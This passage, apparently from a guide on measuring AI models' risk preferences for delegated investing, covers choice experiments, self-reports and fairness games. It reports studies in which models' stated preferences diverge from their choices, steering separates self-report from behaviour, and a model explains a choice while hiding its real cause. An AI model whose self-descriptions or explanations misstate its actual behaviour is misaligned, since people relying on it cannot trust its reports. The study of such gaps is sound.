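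A principal who has only an API can't always distinguish a mild preference from an overwhelming one. If the model picks the same fund 20 times out of 20, the true rate at which it picks that fund could be anything above about 86%. She also uses the same α for every menu, although position effects can differ between menus.

Some APIs also return the log probability of each token. At a temperature of 1, the difference between the log probabilities of "A" and "B" equals the logit gap, so the treasurer can use the same regression as for a model with published weights. She should average several requests, because *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that the log probabilities GPT-4.1 returned for the same prompt fluctuated over two weeks. The hardware and software that serve a model can cause such changes.

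This kind of access is becoming rarer. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can set the temperature or request log probabilities only with reasoning switched off, which GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna allow but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, customers using Claude Opus 5 can still switch reasoning off at most effort levels but can't change the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that reasoning is always on for Claude Fable 5.2 and that requests must leave the temperature out.

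A fixed temperature does not affect the treasurer's estimate of β, because τ cancels when she divides the slopes. Compulsory reasoning matters more, because a model that reasons first, unlike the models Buchanan and Foster tested, writes a different passage each time, and the share of "A" answers is an average over those passages. The logit formula is then an assumption about the model, as it would be for a person, and no longer follows from how the software draws one token. She can still fit the formula, and if she plans to use the model with reasoning on, choices made with reasoning are the ones she needs to predict.

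Reasoning also adds to the cost. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 16,000 questions of 100 tokens each cost about $13. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the output costs another $320.

### Choosing the menus

Buchanan and Foster chose their menus from a grid of 170 funds. They left out pairs in which one fund dominated the other, then used an algorithm to pick the set of pairs that was most informative about both slopes. The algorithm maximises

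mean(Δμ²) × mean(ΔR²) − (mean(ΔμΔR))²

This quantity is large when the menus differ widely in both return and risk and when the two differences do not rise and fall together. It is zero if every menu has the same threshold for β.

For sampled answers, the most useful menus also depend on the model. The information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the riskier fund. This is 0.25 at p = 50% but only about 0.01 at p = 99%, so the treasurer would need about 25 times as many answers to learn as much from a menu where p is 99%. When the model is nearly indifferent, an error in κ also has little effect on the estimate of β, because κ multiplies a utility gap close to zero.

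A close choice is still uninformative if the two funds are nearly identical. The table shows what the treasurer can learn from 100 answers by a model with a β of 0.0045 and a κ of 0.3, at a temperature of 1. For simplicity, it assumes the treasurer already knows κ. The standard error is how far chance alone would typically put the estimate from the true value.

| Menu | Share choosing the riskier fund | Standard error of β |
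|---|---|---|
| (12, 20) over (5, 10) | 82% | 0.0021 |
| (7, 25) over (6, 20) | 49% | 0.0028 |
| (12, 35) over (6, 20) | 63% | 0.0007 |
| (14, 45) over (6, 20) | 50% | 0.0004 |

The best menu pairs funds that differ greatly in risk but have almost the same utility for this model. But to find such a menu, the treasurer needs to know roughly what β is. *Discrete Choice and Competitive Reactions* (2026) notes the same difficulty for logit models in general, where the designer has to assume values for the unknowns before she can choose efficient questions. A wrong assumption wastes money. If β were 0.0114 instead of 0.0045, the model would choose (14, 45) over (6, 20) only about 2% of the time, and she would learn little from most of the answers.

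Buchanan and Foster therefore recommend two rounds of questions. The treasurer first makes a rough estimate from a wide and balanced set of menus. She then concentrates her remaining questions on menus where, by that estimate, the model is nearly indifferent, while keeping some variety in return and risk. Buchanan and Foster wanted every model to face the same menus, so they did not do this, but that reason for spreading questions evenly does not apply to a treasurer testing one model.

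She should also set some menus aside before fitting anything. *Discrete Choice and Competitive Reactions* suggests generating these with the same procedure and making sure none duplicates a menu used for estimation.

### How many answers are enough?

The treasurer may also want to know which way the model leans on one particular menu. For (6, 20) against (12, 35), with a β of 0.0045, a κ of 0.3 and a temperature of 1, the log odds of the riskier fund are

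0.3 × (6 − 0.0045 × 933) = 0.54

and the model chooses that fund 63% of the time. The standard error of an observed share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of answers.

| Answers | Standard error | Range that covers about 95% of results |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 42% to 84% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 54% to 73% |

Twenty answers are too few to distinguish the model's choices from coin tosses. A typical result would be 13 out of 20, and a fair coin gives at least 13 heads about 13% of the time. With 100 answers, a typical result would be 63, which a fair coin reaches less than 1% of the time. Even so, about one in four series of 100 answers would be too close to 50% to rule out chance. With 200 answers, this would happen less than 5% of the time.

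Twenty answers per menu were enough for Buchanan and Foster because they estimated only three numbers from all 16,000 answers, so the errors on individual menus largely cancelled out. A treasurer who needs to estimate β can ask a few times about each of many menus, but one who is about to make a single large decision should ask repeatedly about that exact menu.

The number of answers she needs also depends on how decisive the model is. Near indifference, it grows with (τ/κ)², so she needs nine times as many answers from a model with a κ of 0.1 as from one with a κ of 0.3 to estimate β equally precisely. To halve the standard error for either model, she needs four times as many answers.

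The principal can decide how precise her estimate must be by looking at the thresholds between the funds she might buy. If a rough estimate of the model's preference is 0.005 ± 0.002, a more precise one would not change her prediction for Fund A against Fund B, where the threshold is 0.0167. She would need more answers from the model for (6, 20) against (12, 35), where the threshold of 0.0064 is within the margin of error.

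### The estimates

Buchanan and Foster estimated β between 0.0031 and 0.0114 and κ between 0.039 and 1.482 for the twelve models, all of which were risk averse.

| Model | β | κ | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.311 | 0.889 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.632 | 0.936 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.482 | 0.977 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.162 | 0.939 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.249 | 0.911 |
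| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 0.886 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.098 | 0.897 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.393 | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.488 | 0.750 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.044 | 0.886 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.284 | 0.425 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 | 0.822 |

The measure of fit is R² for the seven models with published weights and pseudo-R² for the five commercial ones, so the fit values cannot be compared between the two groups.

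The lowest and highest values of β would lead to different investments. Suppose the treasurer's reserve is in a fund with a 6% return and a 20% standard deviation, and she asks whether to move it to one with a 12% return and a 35% standard deviation. At a temperature near zero, the fitted formula predicts that Qwen 3 8B would always move the money and Ministral 3 8B would always leave it. At a temperature of 1, it predicts that Qwen 3 8B would move it 73% of the time and Ministral 3 8B 39% of the time. The riskier fund would need a return of 8.6% to match the present one for Qwen 3 8B, and 19.1% for Ministral 3 8B, which is more than any fund in the study offered.

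κ matters to her as well. Both Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 8B favour Fund B over Fund A, but the formula predicts that Gemma 4 would choose it more than 99.9% of the time at a temperature of 1 and Ministral only 55%. Some estimates of κ are imprecise. The 95% range for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite runs from about 0.67 to 1.42.

These results do not show that language models are risk averse in general. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted a different formula to a different gambling task and found strong risk seeking in Claude and DeepSeek models.

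### Sampling error and model error

The reported standard errors for β are tiny, at most 0.0004, but they measure only the uncertainty that remains if the formula is right. Asking more questions reduces that uncertainty but can't correct a formula that describes the model badly.

If the model's weights are published, the treasurer can see model error directly, because the logits involve no random draw. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat every miss in the regression as a departure from the formula. In the invented example, the miss of 0.15 on the last menu would remain even if she ran the model a thousand times.

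Buchanan and Foster also repeated the estimation on menus drawn at random from the same grid. For the seven models with published weights, β changed by at most 12%. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0100, a change that is modest for most purposes but more than four times the standard error of the original estimate. A treasurer who relied on that standard error alone would be too confident in the estimate.

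The fit changed much more. R², the share of the variation in logit gaps that the formula explains, was 0.89 to 0.98 on the designed menus but only 0.48 to 0.71 on the random ones. Part of the drop may be due to smaller differences between the funds. If the formula's error is about one logit on every menu, it explains 94% of the variation when its predicted gaps are typically four logits, and 63% when they are typically 1.3. The treasurer's shortlist probably contains fairly similar funds, so the fit on random menus is the better guide to how well β would predict her choices.

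The estimates of κ were also between 7% and 47% higher on the random menus. One explanation is that each extra unit of utility moves the logits less when the utility gap is already large. An estimate from widely spaced menus would then understate how decisively the model chooses between similar funds.

The pseudo-R² for a closed model is harder to interpret. It usually compares how probable the answers are under the fitted formula with how probable they would be if the model chose "A" equally often on every menu. An indecisive model scores low even when the formula is right. If the true share of "A" answers were always 63% or 37%, a perfect formula would score only about 0.05. The 0.425 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet could therefore reflect indecision, a poor formula, or both.

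The treasurer can separate these explanations by simulation. She generates answers from the fitted formula, using the same menus and number of draws, and computes their pseudo-R². A value near 0.43 means that indecision explains the result, while a value near 0.8 means that the formula is missing something. She can also compare the predicted and observed shares for each menu. With 20 answers per menu and a predicted share near 50% or 60%, about 95% of the differences should be smaller than 22 percentage points. If many more than 5% are larger, chance alone does not explain them.

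### When the formula fits badly

Both estimators return a β for almost any set of choices, including those of a model that doesn't weigh risk in this way. A model that compared ratios of return to standard deviation would appear to have a β between 0.0032 and 0.0064 on the three menus in the regression example. That estimate would depend on which menus the treasurer included, and it would lead her to mispredict the model's choices on new ones, such as (2, 5) against (6, 20).

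Under the quadratic form, gains beyond a return of 1/(2β) count as a loss. This limit falls as β rises, and for Ministral 3 8B it is 44%. If returns follow a bell curve, a fund with an average return of 18% and a standard deviation of 55% would pass that limit in about one year in three. Part of the gain in those years would count against the fund, so Ministral's β is harder to interpret than a β of 0.003, for which the limit is above 160%.

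If the fit is poor, the treasurer should first look at the individual misses. If they occur mainly on the riskiest funds, she can re-estimate β using only funds within the range she would consider for the reserve. She can also estimate separate slopes for μ² and σ² in the regression. The formula for V requires these slopes to be equal, so a clear difference between them is evidence against the formula.

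She can then try other formulas and compare their predictions on the menus she set aside. Prospect theory, for example, measures gains and losses from a reference point, and its formulas can give losses more weight than gains and include distorted probabilities. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine models chose between a gamble and a sure amount, and versions of prospect theory gave the best fit for eight of them. No formula in the study fitted the choices of the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick, well. Loss aversion was weak and inconsistent, so the lack of a special term for losses may not be the main defect in the formula for V.

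A treasurer with a model like that should not use β to predict its choices. She can still repeatedly run each menu she faces in both orders, record how often the model picks each fund, and compare those shares with her own answers. The results are little help in predicting how the model will treat a new fund, so she has to test that fund or make the choice herself.

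## Asking the model what it prefers

The treasurer could ask the model how much risk it would take with her reserve instead of running hundreds of menus. Financial advisers ask their clients similar questions, and *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) gave language models a standard questionnaire from personal finance. It has 13 multiple-choice items, and each answer adds to a risk score. Asking all 13 in eleven wordings produces 143 answers, less than a hundredth of the 16,000 that Buchanan and Foster collected from each commercial model.

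A self-report is useful to the principal only if it predicts the model's choices, so she needs an answer she can check. "I would be cautious with a reserve" is too vague to check, since a risk-averse model can still favour Fund B.

She could instead ask what return a fund with a 20% standard deviation would need to be as good as Fund A. Suppose the model answers 9%. Under the formula for V, the two funds are then equal at

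β = (9 − 5) / ((9² + 20²) − (5² + 10²)) = 4 / 356 = 0.011

If the model's choices imply a β of 0.005, it should have answered 6.6%. In a choice between (6, 20) and (12, 35), where the threshold is 0.0064, a model that acted on its stated β would pick the safer fund, while one with a β of 0.005 would pick the riskier one.

### How well self-reports predict decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, made this kind of numerical comparison using medical diagnoses. They asked four models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate prompt, they asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. From these answers, the researchers estimated how heavily each model weighed a missed illness and a deferral relative to a false alarm. They also asked each model to state those weights.

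The weights determine how probable an illness must be before the model should diagnose it. If the model cannot defer and weights a missed illness nine times as heavily as a false alarm, it should diagnose the illness whenever the probability is above 10%. If it weights a missed illness three times as heavily, the threshold is 25%. A model that reports the first ratio but acts on the second will fail to diagnose patients with probabilities between 10% and 25%, even though its reported ratio implies that it should.

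The table gives the share of decisions that each set of weights reproduced:

| Model | Weights the model stated in general | Weights it stated for the specific case | Weights estimated from its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The comparison favours the estimated weights, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit these same decisions. For Llama, that advantage could explain the whole gap between 60% and 61%. It is less likely to explain the gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which is more than 50 points, because only two ratios were adjusted to fit the decisions. In their answers, all four models put more weight on a missed illness, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied.

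### Why answers and choices can differ

Some of the answers developers use in fine-tuning are about the model itself, so training can teach a model to describe itself as careful without changing which fund it picks.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for this separation inside four small open models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. They added the same pattern while each model answered questionnaires about itself and while it played two gambling games.

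Patterns built from descriptions of risk-takers changed the model's questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but never clearly changed its gambling. Patterns built from the model's own gambling decisions changed its gambling in all 16 tests but only weakly affected its questionnaire answers. By combining the two kinds, Kocielnik and colleagues pushed reported and actual risk-taking in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

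These results show that a model's self-reports can differ from its behaviour, but not how often this happens in a model that nobody has steered. Training can also link the two. Kocielnik and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on risky choices went on to describe themselves as risk-seeking. A self-report can therefore be evidence of how a model behaves, but the treasurer cannot assume that this is true of her model.

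### General principles and particular cases

A model may also state a general principle that doesn't settle a particular case. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, measured how far a model's stated principles differ from its choices in particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions that each set one principle against another, such as whether employees should be paid in proportion to their contribution. They asked each question in eleven wordings and counted how often the model endorsed each principle.

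They then gave the model concrete scenarios with two options, each representing one of the principles. In one scenario, the model chose between a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Another version added that most players had recently taken the gamble. If a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 wordings (82%) and follows it in 5 of 10 scenarios (50%), the deviation is 0.32.

| Subject | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
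|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Risk | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Equality and fairness | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Returning favours and slights | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Other | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| All 23 questions | 0.37 | 0.36 |

These averages measure how far the shares moved, not how often a model reversed its position. GPT-4.1, for example, reversed completely on one of the six risk questions, with a deviation of 1. It endorsed a principle in every wording and followed it in no scenario. Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they could not calculate a deviation for it because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, although it did choose in the concrete scenarios.

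Some deviations do not contradict the stated principle. GPT-4.1 endorsed sacrificing one life to save five, and it steered a car into one person to save five pedestrians. It refused when the car would hit two people, a case the general question did not cover. Likewise, if a model tells the treasurer it would accept more risk for more return, she doesn't learn how much risk it would accept for how much return. She could not have predicted the choice from the principle, whether the model broke it or it was too vague.

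Asking the model to explain its choice may not help either. GPT-4.1 chose a more attractive partner for a man called Peter and a higher-earning one for a woman called Kate, although Peter and Kate had the same looks and income. It explained its choice for Kate by citing compatibility and did not mention her sex, the only thing that distinguished her from Peter. Similarly, a model could give a plausible reason for choosing Fund A when it actually chose the fund because of the order of the list.

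### Letting the model decline to choose

Claude's neutral answers raise a problem with the question's format. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how the measured gap between a model's statements and its choices depends on whether the model may stay neutral. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, two at a time, then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which the two possible actions favoured different values.

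Each procedure produced a ranking of the 16 values. Mahajan and colleagues compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. In some versions the model had to pick a side, and in others it could also answer "equal" or "it depends".

| Stated comparisons | Choices in dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
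|---|---|---|
| Must pick a side | Must pick a side | Varies widely between models, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | Must pick a side | Much higher across models, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models could stay neutral in the stated comparisons, they did so in 48% to 100% of them. Mahajan and colleagues left these neutral answers out of the rankings. The remaining answers, in which the model leaned clearly one way, predicted its forced choices better than answers from the format without a neutral option. That format had also included answers that the model gave only because it had to choose.

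Some models stayed neutral in nearly all the dilemmas, so their rankings rested on only a few choices. For these models, a correlation near zero shows that they rarely took a side, but it is poor evidence that their choices contradict their statements.

Forcing a model to choose between two funds can create an apparent preference. A model with no preference will still answer "A" or "B" if it must, and a treasurer who asks only once will record that answer as a preference. Repeating the question with the funds in both orders exposes many of these false preferences, but it cannot distinguish a model that rates the funds equally from one that lacks a fact it needs.

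She can make that distinction by running the same menus again with two more answers allowed:

| When the model must choose | When it may decline | What she can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Fund B | Fund B | The model leans towards Fund B without being forced to choose |
| Fund B | "The funds are equally good" | The lean is weak, and position or chance may have produced it |
| Fund B | "It depends on when you need the money" | Her instruction leaves out the date, and the forced answer filled the gap |

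The principal should keep the neutral answers. If the model rates (6, 20) and (12, 35) as equally good, its stated β is close to 0.0064, the threshold for that menu. If it answers that the choice depends on something, she has found a tradeoff to settle in her instruction.

The forced answers still matter if her software will require the model to pick a fund. In all three rows of the table, such software would send the money to Fund B. If the model can ask her a question instead, forced tests overestimate how often it will pick a fund, and she should test it with that option available.

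A model may decline to choose for reasons other than indifference. In Yamin and colleagues' study, some models almost always deferred in some of the medical settings, yet became more decisive when the prompt included their own earlier probability estimates. Mikaelson and colleagues had to exclude Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from their analysis because it refused so many questions. In one scenario, about how much autonomy an AI system should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1% when the certain option was. A safety filter produced these refusals without giving a reason, so they are weak evidence about the model's attitude to risk.

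### Choices the model has to carry out

All the evidence so far, including the "revealed" choices in *Alignment Revisited*, comes from hypothetical cases. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object to this in *AI Revealed Preferences*, where twenty models from ten providers had to perform the tasks they chose. Each model named its choice on the first line of its answer and then started work.

In the first experiment, each model chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. At the same output length, models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This difference grew with the models' general capability. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between this difference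 and capability was 0.83.

The second experiment offered pairs of questions to answer. Nearly every model's favourite category was a set of questions designed to draw out the kind of essay that models write when they may write about anything. Wang and colleagues also estimated how particular features of a question affected its chances. They report these effects on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which converts to probabilities:

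| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being chosen over a similar question without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| A good answer could help a great deal | +204 | 76% |
| High risk of causing harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

In the third experiment, models chose between pieces of professional work from different sectors. They favoured scientific and technical services, and tended to avoid real estate, retail, and finance and insurance. The order of the tasks still affected the models' choices when those choices had consequences. When two tasks were equally attractive, the odds of Llama 3.3 70B choosing the first were 257 to 1.

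Making the model carry out its choice rules out one explanation for the results, that models name tasks they would not then do. In experiments with people, real payment also gives participants a reason to choose what they actually want. Wang and colleagues argue that performing the task does the same for a model, but nobody knows whether sorting 160 words is any burden to a model.

The treasurer's case differs in a more important way, because she bears the consequences of the choice. A model's dislike of finance tasks does not reveal its β, and she won't be offering it a choice of tasks. The findings are more relevant to how it might do the work. A model that avoids tedium might skim a list of forty funds, and one that avoids unwelcome truths might not warn her that the reserve is too small. Wang and colleagues measured which tasks models chose, not how well the models did them, so these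 are possibilities for her to check. Wang and colleagues also report that *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found no reliable effect on performance from offering models outcomes they prefer as incentives.

Evidence about money is closer to the principal's problem. Mikaelson and colleagues had models choose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble worth ten tokens on average, first with no stated use for the tokens and then with a consequence, such as a person receiving $10 per token. Eight of nine models responded to at least one kind of consequence. Of the 20 reliable shifts, 18 were towards the guaranteed amount. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, adding the dollars lowered the guaranteed amount it considered as good as the gamble from about 9.1 tokens to 8.4. The consequences were only described in the prompt, but the results show that a model's answers about abstract gambles can understate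 its caution with someone's money.

Abels and colleagues found a related gap in games with monetary payoffs. They estimated models' preferences from their answers in a separate exercise, then used those estimates to predict the final round of each game, when there was nothing left to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model earned for itself. The treasurer could get closer to choices with real consequences by letting the model place small orders through the software she intends to use.

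### Using the answers

Before she writes her menus, the treasurer can ask the model what information it would need to choose a fund for a company reserve. If the answer includes withdrawal notice or the date of the next payroll, she can check whether her list of conflicts covers them. This works even if the model can't describe its own preferences accurately, because she uses the answer only to find tradeoffs to test.

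She should ask the model about its preference in a separate session from the one where she presents the menus. Gu and colleagues warn that a model tends to keep its choices consistent with what it has already stated in the same conversation. Doing both in one session would make the self-report look more accurate than it is, and could also change the choices she is trying to measure.

If the model states a number, the principal can test it against her estimate from its choices. If the stated β is 0.011 and her estimate is 0.005, for example, she can offer menus with thresholds between those values and see which one better predicts what the model chooses. She should first ask for the number in several wordings, because if the answer moves from 7% to 14% with the wording, she has no definite value to test.

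If the self-report does match the model's choices, she can repeat the question after each update as a cheap check. A changed answer is a good reason to rerun the menus early, but she shouldn't skip them just because the answer stays the same, since the model's choices can change even when its self-report doesn't. Skipping them would save little anyway, since Wang and colleagues spent only about $800 on running all twenty models through their experiments.

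## Repeating the test under other wordings, with reasoning and in other decisions

The treasurer now has an estimate of the model's β, but she got it by asking one question in one form. Her software may phrase the question differently and let the model reason before it answers. Later she may ask the same model to divide a bonus pool or negotiate a fee. If any of these differences changes the model's choices, her estimate will mispredict them. She can check whether each one matters by rerunning the test with one change at a time.

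### Three wordings of one question

Buchanan and Foster repeated their estimation with two other prompts on the seven models with published weights. Their original prompt introduces "two options for your annual financial portfolio" and describes each fund in a sentence. The compact prompt drops most of the introduction and lists the figures after equals signs. The neutral prompt keeps full sentences but has the model compare two portfolios and "select" one. All three prompts use the same funds, and none specifies how much risk to take.

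| Model | β, original | β, compact | β, neutral | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 60 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | 1.1 |

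Changing the prompt changes Llama 3.1 8B's β by much more than the gap between models under the original prompt, where the highest β is nearly four times the lowest. Llama 3.1 8B is the second most risk-averse of the seven models under the original prompt, the least risk-averse under the compact one and the most risk-averse under the neutral one. Ministral is the most risk-averse under the original prompt but ranks fourth under both alternatives. A treasurer who chose Llama 3.1 8B for its caution could end up with the least cautious model because her software sends the figures as a list.

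Suppose her reserve is in a fund with a 6% return and a 20% standard deviation, and she considers a fund with a 35% standard deviation. By the fitted formula, Llama 3.1 8B would move the money only if the riskier fund returned at least 15.3% under the original prompt, 6.1% under the compact one and 11.3% under the neutral one. For Gemma 4, the minimum return would be between 9.9% and 10.5% across the prompts. If the riskier fund returned 12%, which fund Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral and Gemma 2 favoured would depend on the wording.

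A model's size does not explain how steady it is. Gemma 4, one of the larger models in the group, is only slightly steadier than Qwen 3 8B, and Llama 3.1 70B is less steady than both. The two models that changed most have the lowest κ, meaning that the funds' figures barely affect their logits. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted formula implies that the higher standard deviation of (12, 35) compared with (6, 20) lowers the riskier fund's logit by 0.33 under the original prompt, but by only 0.003 under the compact prompt, which gives a bare list. A low κ is therefore a reason to test more wordings.

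### Why the standard error gave no warning

The standard error of Llama 3.1 8B's original estimate was 0.0004, and the compact prompt moved the estimate by more than twenty times that amount. The standard error depends on how far the logit gaps scatter around the fitted line. Every menu in the original test used the same prompt, so any effect of the wording on the slopes shifted the line without adding to the scatter. Testing another thousand menus with that prompt would have reduced the standard error without showing the treasurer how much the estimate depends on the wording.

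The other checks showed no sign of a problem either. The formula explained 89% of the variation in this model's logit gaps under both the original and the compact prompt. Under the compact prompt, the model produced no cycles and favoured the better fund in every dominated pair. With the original prompt and a fresh set of menus, its β changed only from 0.0091 to 0.0096.

To measure the effect of wording, the treasurer has to treat each wording as one observation. The standard deviation of the estimates across the three wordings is 0.0045 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.0003 for Gemma 4. Three observations give only a rough estimate of the spread, but they are enough to distinguish these two models.

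Position bias also depends on the prompt. Compared with the original prompt, the compact one raised Ministral's score for treating identical funds equally from 0.09 to 0.72, while the neutral one lowered Gemma 2's from 0.80 to 0.17. The treasurer should therefore measure the effect of list order with the prompt she will use. The comparison of wordings does not cover the five commercial models.

### Reasoning before the answer

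All these models answered with a single letter. In a further test, Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table also shows the average advantage of the favoured position, again divided by κ to express it in points of utility.

| Model | β without reasoning | β with reasoning | Position effect without reasoning | Position effect with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
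| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Reasoning lowered β in two models and raised it in the other two, so the treasurer cannot apply a standard correction to an estimate based on choices a model made without reasoning. Reasoning also made all four models more decisive and increased their position bias, even after allowing for the higher κ. Qwen's bias switched from the first position to the second.

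Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasons may justify the bias instead of correcting it. Each sentence the model writes becomes part of the text from which it computes its next scores. If a slight bias towards the first fund leads the model to open with a sentence favouring that fund, that sentence can strengthen the bias.

These four models have eight or nine billion parameters, and they reasoned only because the prompt told them to. The result may not carry over to the many models that developers now train to reason at length. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, provides some evidence on such training because it includes Microsoft's Phi 4 and two versions that Microsoft trained further for reasoning.

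In one of their tasks, an unemployed worker receives a daily benefit and a new wage offer each day. The worker can accept the wage permanently or wait for a better one, at a known risk of dying first. Someone with a steady attitude to waiting rejects offers below a cut-off wage and accepts offers above it. The two versions of Phi 4 trained to reason chose less consistently in this task than the standard version. Cook and colleagues found a usable cut-off in 758 and 618 experiments with the reasoning versions, compared with 1,029 with the standard one.

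Phi 4 is also fairly small, so this is weak evidence about the largest models. In Yamin and colleagues' medical tests, GPT-5's stated weights matched its decisions better with high reasoning than with minimal, so the amount of reasoning changed its statements, its decisions or both. None of these results shows which way reasoning would move β in a current commercial model. The treasurer should run her test at the reasoning level she will use, and again if she changes it.

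### Dividing money instead of choosing funds

Once a model has handled the reserve well, the treasurer may want it to settle refunds or divide a bonus pool. These decisions involve other people's money, which her test did not cover.

Cook and colleagues studied such choices in ten models with a version of the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money and keeps everything if Player B refuses, so a Player A who cared only about money would offer nothing. As a check, the models also played a game in which Player A divides the pot and Player B chooses which part to take. An even split is then also the best selfish choice, and the models tested offered about half.

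In the dictator game, most of the models still tended towards an even split. Google's Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. The size of the pot made almost no difference.

Cook and colleagues explain these offers with a standard formula for inequality aversion:

v(p) = (1 − p) − g × max(1 − 2p, 0) − e × max(2p − 1, 0)

The weight on having more than the other player is g, and the weight on having less is e. Offering one more percent of the pot lowers Player A's share by one percentage point and narrows the gap by two, so she offers half if g is above 0.5. The estimates of g were between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models whose offers varied, and 0.17 for Maverick. Cook and colleagues cite human values of about 0.42 for g and 0.49 for e, and conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

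The exact sizes of these estimates mean little, because different values fit the offers equally well. The fitted model has three unknowns, which are g, e and the amount of noise. Doubling the noise while raising g from 1.5 to 2.5 and e from 1 to 2.5 leaves the probability of every offer unchanged. The offers still show that g is higher than both human figures, because those are below 0.5 and offers that cluster at half require a g above 0.5.

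Evidence from other games supports the same conclusion. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* estimated GPT-4o's aversion to having more than the other player at 0.67, compared with 0.24 in people. Its aversion to having less was 0.18, close to the human estimate of 0.16. These estimates come from three games, each with six sets of payoffs, and were robust to changes in the stakes and wording.

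### Whose money the model is dividing

A model that gives away half of its own imaginary pot might still protect a client's money. Cook and colleagues asked models either to play Player A or to advise Player A. Their regression implies these average offers:

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing Player A |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% |
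| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% |

Scout and the two Mistral Small models advised the player to keep nearly all the money. Phi 4 and OLMo 2 advised giving away more than half, even though the other player had no power to claim any of it. When Scout made the offer itself, it gave away almost half, so a treasurer who had tested it by asking for advice could wrongly expect it to keep nearly all the money.

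Changing the story around the decision also had a large effect. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The best discount for the trader is again zero. Most models moved closer to offering zero, and both Llama 4 models did so consistently. The models' written reasoning suggests one cause. In the original game, they often referred to academic work on bargaining, and Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by citing the offers that people commonly accept. The trading story made such references less likely.

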